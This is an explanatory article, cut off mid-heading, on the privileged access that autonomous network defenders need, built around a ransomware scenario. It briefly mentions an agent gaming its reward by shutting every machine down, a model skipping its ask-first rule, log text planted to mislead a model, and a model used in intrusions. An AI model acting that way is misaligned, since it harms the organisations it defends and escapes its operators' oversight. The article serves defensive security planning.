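# Privileged Access Required by Autonomous Network Defense Systems

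## What an autonomous network defender is and what privileged access means

An autonomous network defender is software that detects an intrusion into a computer network, chooses a response and carries it out without a person ordering each step. It might cut a machine off from the network, disable a user's account or undo an intruder's changes. To do this, it needs privileged access, which lets its holder read or change other people's machines, accounts or data in ways an ordinary user cannot. Attackers look for this kind of access. A defender with a lot of it can stop an attack quickly, but can also do a great deal of harm if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over.

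Experts disagree about what counts as an autonomous network defender. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 specialists for *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a roadmap from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute, and found that their definitions differed markedly. The definitions varied in the tasks they gave the software, the boundary it had to stay inside, how far it could act on its own decisions, and what remained for humans to do. A NATO research group, for instance, imagined agents that hide on military networks and destroy enemy malware there. CSET's more civilian definition covers systems that harden a network, detect threats, respond to intrusions and recover from them "without direct human tasking". These systems stay inside the organization's own network and never attack anyone outside it. They can make high-stakes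 decisions without prior approval, but only within bounds that people have set, and people still design, test and audit them.

The argument for automating the response to an attack, as well as its detection, is that automation is faster. Just before invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia released HermeticWiper, a program that leaves computers unable to start. According to CSET, engineers had analysed it and supplied signatures for detecting it within hours, yet it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later. Most work on AI for security had gone into detection, leaving humans to decide how to respond.

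### From fixed scripts to language models

Fixed rules came first, each linking one alert to one script, such as one that blocks an internet address after twenty failed logins. Security teams also write playbooks, which *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes as steps for people to perform in particular situations. Software can run many of the same steps. Both rules and playbooks cover only the situations their writers foresaw.

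In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found and patched flaws in their own software and exploited flaws in their rivals', without human help. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of the field with this contest. It notes that the winning programs handled only file formats and classes of flaw that the organizers had fixed in advance. The programs used almost no machine learning.

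This type of defender arrived with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. From 2021, defence laboratories in several countries built simulated networks for training such agents, and the Australian simulator became the basis for a series of public contests called CAGE. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, these agents are good at fast tactical choices, such as which machine to contain or which firewall rule to change, but poor at coping with a network laid out differently from the one they trained on. One reason, according to CSET, is that the shape of the neural network fixes the list of devices and actions before training begins, so it was unclear how anyone would add a new laptop to the network a trained agent defends. An agent rewarded only for keeping malware off all systems can also achieve its goal by turning them all off, which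 does more harm the more machines it has the power to turn off.

Language models avoid the fixed list. They read logs and alerts as text and already have general security knowledge, so they don't need retraining for each network. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that one defender built purely on a language model matched the strongest reinforcement-learning agent submitted to the second CAGE contest. Other teams combine the two methods. Language models also have different weaknesses from reinforcement-learning agents. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) names two: the models propose actions that look plausible but do not suit the incident, and in a long incident they lose track of what they found earlier.

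It is still hard to say how much that matters in practice. The benchmark *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 leading models on compromised cloud machines. Each model received the disk contents and a security product's alerts, and had to write a report and a repair plan. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to, but did much worse at searching the disk for intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten test machines. The benchmark covers only analysis after the fact, on one machine at a time, so it doesn't show how the models would perform against an intruder who is still active.

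Language models are nonetheless used in security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organization's alerts and respond to incidents. SC Media, a trade outlet, cites a Google blog post in describing Google agents that cut a half-hour investigation to a minute. According to the article, the agents would next contain threats by following playbooks, supervised by analysts who keep the high-impact decisions. Some designs keep the old scripts and add a model on top of them. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the model can only choose from a fixed list of intended actions. A separate manager component turns that choice into a ready-made command, checks each argument, and passes the command to a small program on the affected machine.

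Attackers have the same technology. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a campaign in which its model, Claude, had broken into several networks with little human direction. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that a single person can launch an offensive agent with little infrastructure, whereas a defensive agent needs extensive integration with the organization's systems, and much of that integration is granting it access.

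In 2023 CSET found that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defense system in operation, though narrower products do act without human approval. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes a feature called automatic attack disruption, which contains accounts and machines on its own. Microsoft says the feature stops ransomware in three minutes on average and acts only when it is more than 99.99% confident of an attack. It meets the plain definition of an autonomous defender but not CSET's, which requires a system to compose its own courses of action across the whole job from hardening to recovery.

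### The network and the intruder

Five parts of a company network come up constantly in discussions of what a defender can reach.

- A host is any single machine on the network: a laptop, a server or a virtual machine.
- An endpoint detection and response (EDR) sensor is a program on each host that records activity and can act on the host. A central console controls all the sensors.
- The directory holds the organization's accounts and decides who may log in where.
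- A domain controller is a server that runs the directory on a Windows network. Whoever controls it controls every account in the directory.
- The log store collects records from hosts, the directory and network equipment in one place, where people and programs can search them.

The domain controller matters most to an attacker. Its database contains a scrambled form of every account's password, and an attacker who copies that database can log in as the most powerful users. Machines all over the network depend on the domain controller for logins, so it has to accept connections from them, and those connections can also carry ransomware outwards. Microsoft reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of the human-operated attacks it sees, and that in more than 35% the domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware.

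Consider a company with 1,000 hosts, each with an EDR sensor, and an intruder who wants to encrypt as many of them as possible and demand a ransom. The attack runs in this order:

1. The intruder gains control of one employee's laptop.
2. On that laptop the intruder creates a new user account, as a way back in if someone closes the first one.
3. The intruder searches the laptop's memory and finds the credential of an administrator who once logged in to repair it. (A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that proves an identity to a system.)
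4. With the administrator's credential the intruder logs in to other hosts and maps the network.
5. The intruder logs in to the domain controller.
6. There the intruder creates spare administrator accounts and weakens the antivirus settings that the domain controller distributes to every host.
7. From the domain controller the intruder starts encrypting the other hosts over the network.

The early steps take days, but the last one takes minutes. Microsoft's *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (2026) describes a criminal group that sometimes deploys ransomware within a day of first entry, though many of its attacks last five or six days. Once encryption begins, it can affect hundreds or thousands of machines within minutes. A human team has a fair chance of interrupting steps 1 to 6 if it notices them, but almost no chance of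 interrupting step 7.

A real attack on a small-to-medium manufacturer, using ransomware called Akira, followed nearly the same course. This account comes from Microsoft, whose software defended the network. The attacker probably came in through the company's remote-access system and tried to extract passwords from many machines at once, and the software responded by containing the first stolen account. The attacker then obtained a domain administrator's credential, logged in to the domain controller and created two new administrator accounts. When the attacker tried to run the ransomware there, the software contained the administrator's account, one of the new accounts and the machine the attacker was working from. The attacker logged in again with the second new account, which had not been used before, and began encrypting machines over the network. The software then contained that account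 and the domain controller itself, which blocked the encryption on every targeted machine that had a sensor.

The vendor chose this successful case, so it can't be used to judge how often the product fails, but it does show what access is required. The defender could not have succeeded by acting only on laptops and ordinary accounts. It had to restrict the company's most important server while that server kept handling everyone's logins.

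### Visibility, authority and credentials

A defender's access grant has at least three parts, and an organization can set each one separately.

Visibility covers the logs, running processes, memory, network traffic and account activity that the defender can read. In the Akira case, the attacker may have found the administrator's credential on machines without a sensor, which the software could not read. Credentials determine what the systems let the defender do. Authority is what the organization permits it to do without further approval.

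The last two are easy to confuse because "authorized" can mean either in ordinary speech. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the source of much of computer security's vocabulary, uses "authorize" for the technical grant. It uses "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before using an access, meant to make room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Prescripts largely determine authority in the sense above.

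Suppose the 1,000-host company hires an outside firm to watch its network at night, and the firm's account on the EDR console can cut off any host. One night the firm's analyst notices the stolen administrator's credential in use on the server that takes customer orders. The firm's access lets the analyst cut that server off, but the firm lacks the authority to do so alone, because its contract requires a manager at the company to agree before it takes a production service offline. The analyst therefore has to phone a manager. NIST describes similar arrangements, in which service providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems while contracts restrict which decisions they may make, such as deactivating a service immediately to contain an incident. NIST also expects an organization's own policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and it notes that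 senior leadership may reserve the most serious decisions for itself, such as shutting down a critical service.

When a language model replaces the human analyst, the formal arrangement stays the same. The model's credentials work whether or not it asks before acting, so the rule that it must ask first holds only as long as the model follows it. An attacker who steals the firm's account is not bound by the contract. NIST therefore tells organizations to plan for the possibility that attackers compromise a provider or that the provider's own staff turn malicious. How much harm a compromised defender can do depends on its credentials, regardless of what it is authorized to do.

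Withholding authority also has a drawback, since a defender that waits for approval at every step loses its speed, as CSET observes. In the interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one SOC practitioner called automated actions too risky, while another thought delay was the bigger danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument is persuasive for an office worker's account but much less so for the account that runs the order system.

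### Least privilege, and why a defender strains it

Security engineers have had a standard rule for how much access to give since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can interfere with one another and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

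The principle is easy to apply to a payroll program, because anyone can work out before installing it that it needs the payroll database and perhaps a printer. The machines a defender needs access to depend on the attack. In the 1,000-host company, the attack starts on one laptop, and nobody knows beforehand which one. To respond, the defender may need rights over that laptop, the administrator's account, a few other hosts and the domain controller. Before the attack, the only set of machines certain to include the right ones is all 1,000. The defender can therefore hold rights over the whole network and still satisfy the wording of the principle, but this does almost nothing to limit the damage from an error, which is the principle's main purpose.

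Uncertainty about the target justifies letting the defender act on any host, but not letting it take every kind of action there. A defender can have the right to disconnect a laptop without the right to rewrite its files. It also does not need the ability to disconnect all hosts in the same minute, even if it must be able to disconnect any one of them. Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles "serve best as warnings". If a design violates one, they wanted the designer to check that the resulting trouble is either accounted for or unimportant.

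Engineers have several ways to narrow a defender's access so that it gets rights over a host only when an alert names that host, and loses them afterwards. But a defender that can grant itself rights over a laptop as soon as an alert appears can reach that laptop at any time, even if it has no standing rights over it. This follows from Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning about access that changes over time. To learn whether a user called O'Hara can reach a certain file, they wrote, one must check his present access, whether he can change the list of people who have access, and whether he can change who may change that list.

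## What the defender must be able to see

No single set of records shows all seven steps of the attack on the 1,000-host company. Some steps leave traces only on the laptop and others only on the domain controller, so a defender that reads only one source will miss the steps recorded elsewhere. Vendors therefore build defenders that read nearly everything. According to SC Media, Google's agents combine signals from hosts, account systems, networks, cloud services, firewalls and application logs. Read access to some of these sources is enough to let someone take over the network.

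### Five sources and the steps they reveal

**EDR records.** The sensor on each host records which programs start, which files they change and which connections they open. Without these records the defender would miss step 2, because an account that exists only on one laptop never appears in the company's directory. Microsoft's *Create and manage roles for role-based access control* lists a permission called "View data" for reading security records, separate from the permissions to respond to an attack or open a live session. (Customers who joined after February 2025 get a newer, unified system of roles.)

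EDR records have gaps. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a comparison in which the detection rules of three products covered only 48% to 55% of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack methods. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells automated attack testing. While building a test of AI agents that configure Microsoft's EDR product, they found that some events in a host's own logs did not reliably reach the central records. They had to fetch those logs over a remote administration link, which requires a login on every host.

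**Live queries.** The defender can also query a host directly, for instance to list the running programs or to copy a file or the contents of memory. This matters most at step 3, where an EDR record may show that a strange program read the laptop's memory but not what the program found. To learn that the administrator's credential was there, the defender has to search the same memory, and it then holds the same credential as the intruder.

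**Network traffic.** Network sensors record which machine contacted which, when, and how much data moved. They also cover machines that have no EDR sensor, so if the intruder maps the network from such a machine in step 4, the mapping may appear only in network records. Reading these records requires access to the network equipment or the log store, but no rights on the hosts.

Encryption hides the contents of most traffic. To read them, a company can send its web traffic through a proxy, a server that decrypts each connection, inspects it and encrypts it again. This could reveal the commands the intruder sends to the laptop after step 1. The proxy works only if every host trusts the certificates it issues, so anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate almost any website to the company's staff.

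**Directory logs.** In steps 4 and 5 the intruder uses a real administrator's credential, so each login looks ordinary on the machine that receives it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 227 successful attacks on a US supercomputing center over 20 years and found that valid user accounts, often with stolen credentials, were the most common way in. The directory's logs can show one account logging in to dozens of machines within an hour, and they also show the spare administrator accounts from step 6. On a Windows network the domain controllers keep these logs, and an administrator can let a program read them without giving it control over accounts.

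**Cloud audit logs** record what each account does in a customer's cloud systems. None of the seven steps happens in the cloud, so the company could do without them in this attack. But if it kept its backups with a cloud provider, the intruder would want to delete them before step 7, and the provider's log might be the only record of the deletion. A read-only role in the cloud account is enough to read that log.

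Permission to read records need not include permission to choose what the sensors collect. An intruder could use the second permission to turn off recording. Palo Alto Networks' *Log Collection permissions* separates the two. In its example roles, first-line analysts have no access to the collection settings, and more senior analysts can only view them.

### Why reading is privileged

A sensor can observe every other program only from deep inside the operating system. On Windows, most security products do this by hooking into the kernel, the core of the operating system, as Petri's *Windows 11 25H2* explains. The journalist Eric Geller calls the kernel the system's "most powerful environment". Programs depend on it to open files and start other programs, so code in the kernel can watch them, stop them or crash the whole machine. The parts of a sensor outside the kernel usually run under the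 most powerful account on the host. Even a sensor installed only to read therefore has enough access to do almost anything on that host.

Microsoft wants to move these products out of the kernel, after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers in 2024. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview in which selected vendors could start building products that run like ordinary applications. CIO Dive reports that Microsoft and its partners have said little publicly about the project and seem to recognize how hard the rewrite will be. Microsoft presents the change as a way to make computers more reliable and easier to recover. The sensor would still need data on what every program on the host is doing.

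The data itself can also give its reader control. Memory can hold credentials, as in step 3, and programs sometimes write passwords and tokens into their logs. *Artifact Security*, from the documentation for Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from hosts, warns that a user with the right to collect evidence has many ways to take those hosts over, such as copying the memory of the Windows login process or the domain controller's password database. An intruder who captured a defender with this right could copy the database and go almost straight from step 1 to step 5. The documentation describes Velociraptor's finer restrictions as protection against accidents and the right to collect evidence at all as the real security boundary. It also advises special care before letting outside automation order collections.

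Some products give software the right to act along with the right to read. Microsoft's "live response" is a remote shell, which lets an analyst type commands on another machine. Microsoft offers human analysts a basic role that can list processes and download files of up to 3 GB, but cannot run scripts. For software that uses the programming interface, Microsoft's *Run live response commands on a device* instead requires a single permission that covers fetching files, placing files and running scripts from the company's library. A later guide from another vendor, Axonius' *Microsoft Defender ATP*, lists the same permission. An autonomous defender that fetches a suspicious file this way therefore also has a credential that can run scripts on the host. Microsoft even uses a script to list a machine's processes in one walk-through, writing the list to a file and then fetching the file.

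CrowdStrike shows that vendors can separate the ability to inspect a host from the ability to change it, at least for simple queries. Its *Real Time Response* describes a set of tools that list processes and read files on a host but include no commands for repairing or administering it. Access to memory is harder to separate. According to BlinkOps' *Run command on a single host*, a third-party guide, CrowdStrike's command for copying memory belongs to the same class as those for deleting files and shutting the machine down. Carbon Black's *Live Response* explains that its own tool writes a copy of the memory to the host's disk, downloads it and then deletes it, so reading memory requires the right to delete files.

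Even when a product separates reading from acting, a bug can remove the separation. Velociraptor disclosed two such flaws in summer 2026. *CVE-2026-64954* (2026) let analysts launch new evidence collections on hosts without the permission normally required. *CVE-2026-19583* (2026), which Velociraptor rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, let some users with evidence-collection rights run arbitrary commands on hosts.

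### How few alerts come from successful attacks

An agent in a training simulator receives a tidy summary of each machine's state, but a defender on a real network has to work from alerts, almost none of which concern a successful attack. Yang and colleagues analyzed 115.6 million alerts from the supercomputing center's network monitoring between 2018 and 2022. The alerts averaged 134,738 a day until August 2020 and 24,965 a day from December 2020, with better-tuned rules and a system that automatically blocked some attackers.

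In the later period, successful attacks accounted for 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts, or 0.01%. One attack, on a badly configured database server, produced 1,101 of the 1,114. Without it, the share would have been about one in a million.

Failed attacks accounted for another 27% of the alerts. At least 49% were "benign triggers", correct alerts about legitimate activity, such as tests of the center's defenses by a security firm it had hired. The researchers could not confidently explain the rest. In *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, SOC staff also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. Automatic blocking handled 45% of the center's alerts, which still left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

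The network alerts also missed a lot. In the database attack, the intruder got in at 3:42 a.m. without setting off an alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the compromised server started scanning 250 outside machines, and an analyst noticed the attack at 7:11. Network alerts failed to reveal four of the 11 successful attacks in the four years, including cases where the intruder stole only a little data or sent only a few phishing emails. Account owners or other tools found those. The figures come from one research network that is unusually open to outsiders, and they leave out alerts from hosts, so an ordinary company's figures could be quite different.

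### Why a second source helps, and when it doesn't

When real attacks are very rare, even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 alerts, or 0.01%, come from a real attack. A test that catches 99% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 10 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If the defender cut off a host for every flagged alert, it would be wrong about 100 times for each time it was right.

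If the defender checks those 1,010 alerts against a second source with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first's, the second source will flag about 10 of the 1,000 false alerts (1%) and about 10 of the real ones (99%). About half of the remaining alerts are then real. Each independent test multiplies the odds that a flagged alert is real by 99, the ratio of the 99% detection rate to the 1% false-alarm rate. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to 1 to 101 after one test, and are roughly even after two. A third test would raise them to about 97 to 1.

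This is a strong argument for giving a defender several sources, but real sources tend to raise false alerts on the same activity. Suppose the company's administrator scans the network for machines that need updates. The EDR records show an unusual program, the network sensors show connections to every host, and the directory logs show a burst of logins. All three records are accurate, but they look like step 4. If 200 of the 1,000 false alerts came from activity like this, and the second source always flagged it too, those 200 would remain, along with 8 of the other 800. The defender would have 208 false alerts for 10 real ones, instead of 10 false alerts for 10 real ones.

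Several sources can also miss the same attack. An intruder with an administrator's credential looks like the administrator in many of them. An intruder who controls a host can alter what that host reports, or plant text in its logs to mislead a language model.

The defender can tell the administrator's scan from an attack only if it knows details of the particular company, such as its maintenance schedule. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study in which knowledge of the specific network improved people's judgments of alerts more than general expertise did. That knowledge isn't always written down. Yang and colleagues found scanners that the center's own security staff had set up without documenting them properly. A defender may therefore need to read work schedules and repair tickets as well as logs, which further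 widens its access. Passing doubtful alerts to a person only partly solves the problem, because the 2023 paper cites evidence that people get worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails become rarer.

### The costs of broad visibility

The records used to detect intruders also contain private information about staff. To notice that an administrator's account is active at an odd hour, the defender needs logs showing when the administrator usually works, and those logs also show everyone else's hours. EDR records show which programs each employee runs. Decrypted traffic can include private messages, bank details and medical information. Velociraptor's documentation warns companies to limit even the reader role to people they trust with personal information, since that role can view everything the tool has collected.

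A company can limit some of what the defender sees. Yang and colleagues did most of their analysis on scrambled network addresses, and only the researchers who worked closely with the SOC saw parts of the real ones. A defender can look for patterns in scrambled addresses, but it has to identify a laptop before disconnecting it. Limits on file types interfere less with the defender's work. One Microsoft permission for investigating alerts allows downloads of program files only, so an analyst can fetch a suspected virus but not an employee's documents.

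Storage limits how far back the defender can look. The supercomputing center deleted its records of individual connections after two years because they took up much more space than its alerts. To save analysts' attention, its monitoring software also merged repeated scanning alerts into summaries that left out the scanned machines, and nearly half of the alerts in the later period no longer identified a target. The researchers searched a year of connection logs and found that the database intruder had scanned the center's network on five separate days about a month before the attack. Investigations after an attack took 53 days on average, and the longest took 253.

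The longer a company keeps its records, the more an intruder gains by stealing them. In the 1,000-host company, the log store would contain a map of the network and a list of which administrators use which machines, and it might contain saved copies of memory with working credentials in them. An intruder with the defender's read-only account could get most of what steps 3 and 4 provide without touching another host. The company could remove the most dangerous part of the store by deleting each memory copy when an investigation ends and changing any password found in it, but it would have to keep the map and the list of administrators because the defender needs them every day.

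## How a defender cuts a machine off from the network

Once a defender has worked out from its records that an intruder controls a host, it can isolate the host, which means cutting it off from the network, usually except for its connection to the security console. The intruder in the 1,000-host company needs the network for steps 4 to 7, so isolating the first laptop before step 4 would probably end the attack. The defender doesn't need a login on the laptop because the EDR sensor is already running on it. The defender needs only permission to send commands to the sensor through the console.

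### One isolation order from start to finish

If the laptop carries Microsoft's sensor, the defender sends the console a web request with the laptop's ID, the type of isolation and a comment giving the reason. It attaches a token, a credential that identifies the defender's account and shows what the account may do.

The console checks the token for the Machine.Isolate permission. According to Microsoft, a person making the request also needs the role permission "Active remediation actions" and access to the group of machines that includes the laptop. Microsoft lists those two conditions only for people's logins, so a program with its own token can apparently isolate any host the company has enrolled. The console accepts up to 100 requests a minute and 1,500 an hour, so an intruder who stole the defender's token could cut off all 1,000 hosts in about ten minutes.

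If the token passes, the console replies that it has created the order, and sends the order to the sensor. The reply doesn't confirm that the laptop has been cut off from the network. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* explains that if the laptop is switched off, the console keeps trying for up to three days. After that, an administrator has to send the order again. Red Canary's *Contain Threats with Network Isolation* describes orders that wait in a queue until the machine next connects.

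The sensor then sets a filter on the laptop to drop all traffic except the console's. CrowdStrike's *Hosts* describes a similar filter that also allows traffic to and from any addresses the customer has listed in advance. Because the filter runs on the host, an intruder who controls the host may be able to remove it. On Linux, Microsoft's sensor relies on the system's ordinary firewall, and isolation ends as soon as an administrator adds or changes a firewall rule. An intruder with administrator rights could presumably end isolation the same way.

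Isolation can also cut off more than the defender intended. Palo Alto Networks warns that its version blocks network file storage, so programs that keep their files on a server may stop working. An isolated laptop that sends all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted link to the company's network, also loses contact with Microsoft's console, so it cannot receive the order to end the isolation.

Once the filter is in place, the console marks the host as isolated. Elastic's *Isolate a host* tells customers to confirm the isolation in the host's action history. To release the host, the defender sends another request and the sensor removes the filter. If an isolated Windows machine stops responding, an administrator can download a script that releases only that machine and expires after three days.

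Microsoft has published the timings of one automatic isolation, at the direct-selling company QNET. It took 128 seconds from the first alert, of which 102 were spent deciding what to do, 14 starting the response, and 12 isolating the machine. Microsoft chose the case to promote the feature, and the 128 seconds exclude the time before the first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the malicious file at some point in the hour before that alert.

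### What else the permission allows

Vendors use different names for the right to isolate a machine and attach different powers to it. In the table, the SentinelOne names come from Check Point's *Appendix F*, a guide to connecting the two companies' products, and the Trend Micro name comes from BlinkOps' *Isolate Endpoint*.

| Product | Permission to isolate | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | Machine.Isolate | Releasing hosts |
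| CrowdStrike Falcon | Hosts: Write | Releasing hosts, hiding them from the console, suppressing their alerts |
| Elastic Defend | Host Isolation | Releasing hosts |
| SentinelOne | Disconnect From Network | Releasing hosts takes a separate permission, Reconnect To Network |
| Trend Vision One | Response Management - isolate endpoint | Works only alongside permission to view and search responses |

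Microsoft uses one permission for both isolating and releasing machines, so an intruder who took control of the defender could reconnect a laptop that a human analyst had isolated. SentinelOne uses separate permissions, so a company can let the defender disconnect machines but allow only people to reconnect them.

CrowdStrike's permission is the broadest of the five. A command reference hosted by Mintlify lists the same "Hosts: Write" permission for containing a host, suppressing its alerts and hiding it. CrowdStrike's console reports no new detections from a hidden host. An intruder who stole a credential meant for isolating infected machines could therefore use it to conceal them.

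Language models can already use these functions. Google's *SentinelOne SOAR Integration* describes a ready-made tool that an AI agent can call to disconnect a host. According to Google's *CrowdStrike Falcon Integration*, the automation platform stores the ID and secret that the CrowdStrike tool uses. The model therefore doesn't need to read them.

### Cutting off a machine that has no sensor

Printers, cameras and visitors' laptops usually have no EDR sensor, so the defender has to block them from outside.

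**Refusal by other hosts.** Microsoft's "contain device" action makes every host running Microsoft's sensor block traffic to and from the suspect machine. A program needs the same Machine.Isolate permission for this as for ordinary isolation. The suspect machine can still reach the internet and any machine without a sensor. The order can take up to five minutes to reach the other hosts, which is slow against ransomware that spreads within minutes. Microsoft also recommends containing no more than 100 machines at a time, because containing more may slow the hosts doing the blocking. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an unsigned analysis, notes that this method does little for a laptop in a coffee shop with no protected machines nearby. The laptop's own sensor could still isolate it.

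**Switch ports.** Machines in an office plug into switches, which pass traffic between them. A defender with an administrator's login on a switch can turn off one port or move it to a quarantine network. This works on any machine connected by cable, and an intruder on that machine can't undo it from there. It also cuts off anything else that shares the port, and the login usually lets its holder reconfigure the whole switch.

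Some companies run a network access control server, which decides which devices may join the wired and wireless networks. A defender with an administrator account on that server can quarantine a device on any switch or wireless access point the server manages, without a login on each one. Like a switch, the server normally can't cut off an employee's laptop at home.

**Firewalls.** A firewall filters traffic between parts of a network, or between the network and the internet. A defender with permission to edit its rules can cut off many infected hosts at once from the intruder's outside server. But the firewall can't stop two laptops on the same side of it from infecting each other, and one bad rule can disconnect a whole office.

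For machines that can run a sensor, EDR isolation usually needs the narrowest credential. An intruder who steals a credential with Microsoft's isolation permission can disrupt work by disconnecting and reconnecting machines, but one who steals a firewall administrator's login could also open new routes into the network. A company with many machines that lack sensors may still have to give its defender a broader credential.

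### What isolation leaves in place

Isolation leaves the intruder's software on the machine. In the 1,000-host company, the laptop would still have the malware and the extra account from step 2, so the intruder could return as soon as someone reconnected the laptop. Malware that doesn't need outside instructions could also keep encrypting the laptop's own files.

The administrator's credential from step 3 is a bigger problem, because the intruder can use it from any other host. Microsoft acknowledges that isolating only the device or only the user leaves gaps. Its "contain user" action makes every supported host with Microsoft's sensor block network logins and file-sharing connections from a suspect account, and it ends the account's remote sessions. Microsoft says this works even against a domain administrator's account, which controls the whole directory.

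Containing a user doesn't disable the account in the directory, which requires different rights, so the account may still work on machines without a sensor and in cloud services. The restriction ends automatically within five days. Lifting it earlier requires the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft says companies should keep for emergencies or for tasks that no lesser role can do. When a domain controller enforces the restriction, it also changes a policy shared by all the domain controllers, which are the company's most important servers.

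### Milder steps

Isolating a computer usually stops its user from working, so a false alarm is very disruptive. Microsoft claims 99% precision for automatic isolation, which would mean that about one isolation in 100 hits a healthy machine. It claims 99% or higher for its automatic containment actions in general. According to trackr.live, the 99% describes Microsoft's detectors, and the error rate at a particular company could differ.

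Palo Alto Networks' *Precision Privilege Containment in the Era of High-Velocity Adversaries* (2026), a sales paper, argues that fear of this disruption makes analysts wait too long to disconnect a machine. According to the paper, the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025 reached data theft within 72 minutes. It proposes restricting what the user and the intruder can do on the machine while leaving it connected.

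The narrowest restriction is to stop one malicious program and block its file. This is enough if the program is the intruder's only foothold and hasn't yet stolen any credentials. Microsoft also offers a broader restriction that allows a program to run only if it is signed with a Microsoft-issued certificate. CIAOPS's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Restrict app execution* notes that attackers can get around this with Microsoft's own tools, although most will eventually need some other program. The QNET attack used a Windows tool signed by Microsoft, which the restriction would presumably have allowed.

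A defender can also take away administrator rights on the machine. Palo Alto Networks describes two levels of response:

- At lower risk, the user must pass an extra login check before running anything with administrator rights, and can't run powerful tools such as PowerShell with those rights at all.
- At high risk, the software removes administrator rights completely and blocks unsigned programs and programs downloaded from the internet.

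Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks told SC Media that such steps give a technician time to investigate while "stopping the bleeding". Whether they are enough depends on how far the attack has gone. In the 1,000-host company, creating an account in step 2 and searching memory for credentials in step 3 would normally require administrator rights. Removing those rights immediately after step 1 could stop the attack, but after step 3 the intruder could use the stolen credential on another machine.

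Requiring a new login with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, works against an intruder who has only a password. It does much less against malware on the laptop, which can wait for the real user to log in and then act in that session. All these steps leave the network connection open, so an intruder could keep copying files that the employee can read. Isolation is safer once there are signs of copying or movement to other hosts.

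### Machines that defenders usually spare

Companies often exempt machines whose loss would stop many other things from working:

- **Domain controllers:** If a company has only one, isolating it blocks most new logins across the network.
- **DNS and DHCP servers:** DNS servers translate names into network addresses, so without them programs can't find the servers they need. DHCP servers assign addresses to machines, and without them new arrivals can't join the network.
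- **Servers that run virtual machines:** Microsoft warns that isolating a server running Hyper-V, its virtualization software, cuts off every virtual machine on it.
- **Medical equipment:** A bedside monitor might continue measuring a patient's heartbeat while its alarms no longer reach the nurses' station.
- **Industrial equipment:** If a defender isolates the computer that controls a chemical process, the process may continue while operators can no longer see or adjust it.

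Microsoft limits automatic isolation to workstations. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a partial block for domain controllers, DNS servers and DHCP servers. The software identifies the server's role and blocks only the functions that the attack is using. The domain controller in the Akira attack needed this kind of block.

Medical and industrial equipment is harder to protect this way, since much of it can't run an EDR sensor. Hosts with sensors can block traffic to and from it, but two factory machines without sensors could still reach each other. A firewall around the factory's network is often a better option. In an emergency, the defender can block traffic between the factory and the offices while the machines inside continue to communicate, as long as the factory doesn't depend on a server outside it.

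Vendors disagree about exemptions. Trend Micro recommends excluding critical devices from certain response actions. Microsoft lets customers exempt machines from automatic containment but advises them to exempt only a few. Its partial containment makes that advice easier to follow.

The defender won't remove an intruder from an exempted machine. If the 1,000-host company exempted its domain controller from every response, the intruder could still use it to encrypt the other hosts in step 7, even if the defender had isolated the first laptop. Microsoft also allows exemptions for whole ranges of network addresses. Such an exemption could protect an intruder's own device if the device obtained an address in the range.

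Exceptions to isolation carry a similar risk. A company can let chosen programs or addresses through the filter, for instance so technicians can repair an isolated laptop remotely. Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* warns that every such exception weakens isolation, and a rule that names a program but no address lets that program connect anywhere. According to trackr.live, automatic isolation applies these exceptions by default once a company has defined them. If an intruder was controlling the laptop through the same remote-repair program the company had exempted, isolation might not cut the intruder off.

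## The rights needed to expel an attacker and repair machines

After isolating the laptop, the defender still has to expel the intruder from the 1,000-host company by closing every account the intruder can use and then repairing every machine the intruder changed. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025), an announcement from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a database of such countermeasures and a web application that assembles them into a plan. Closing an ordinary employee's account requires modest rights, but expelling an intruder who has reached the domain controller requires the same rights as the company's top administrators.

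### Closing accounts and sessions

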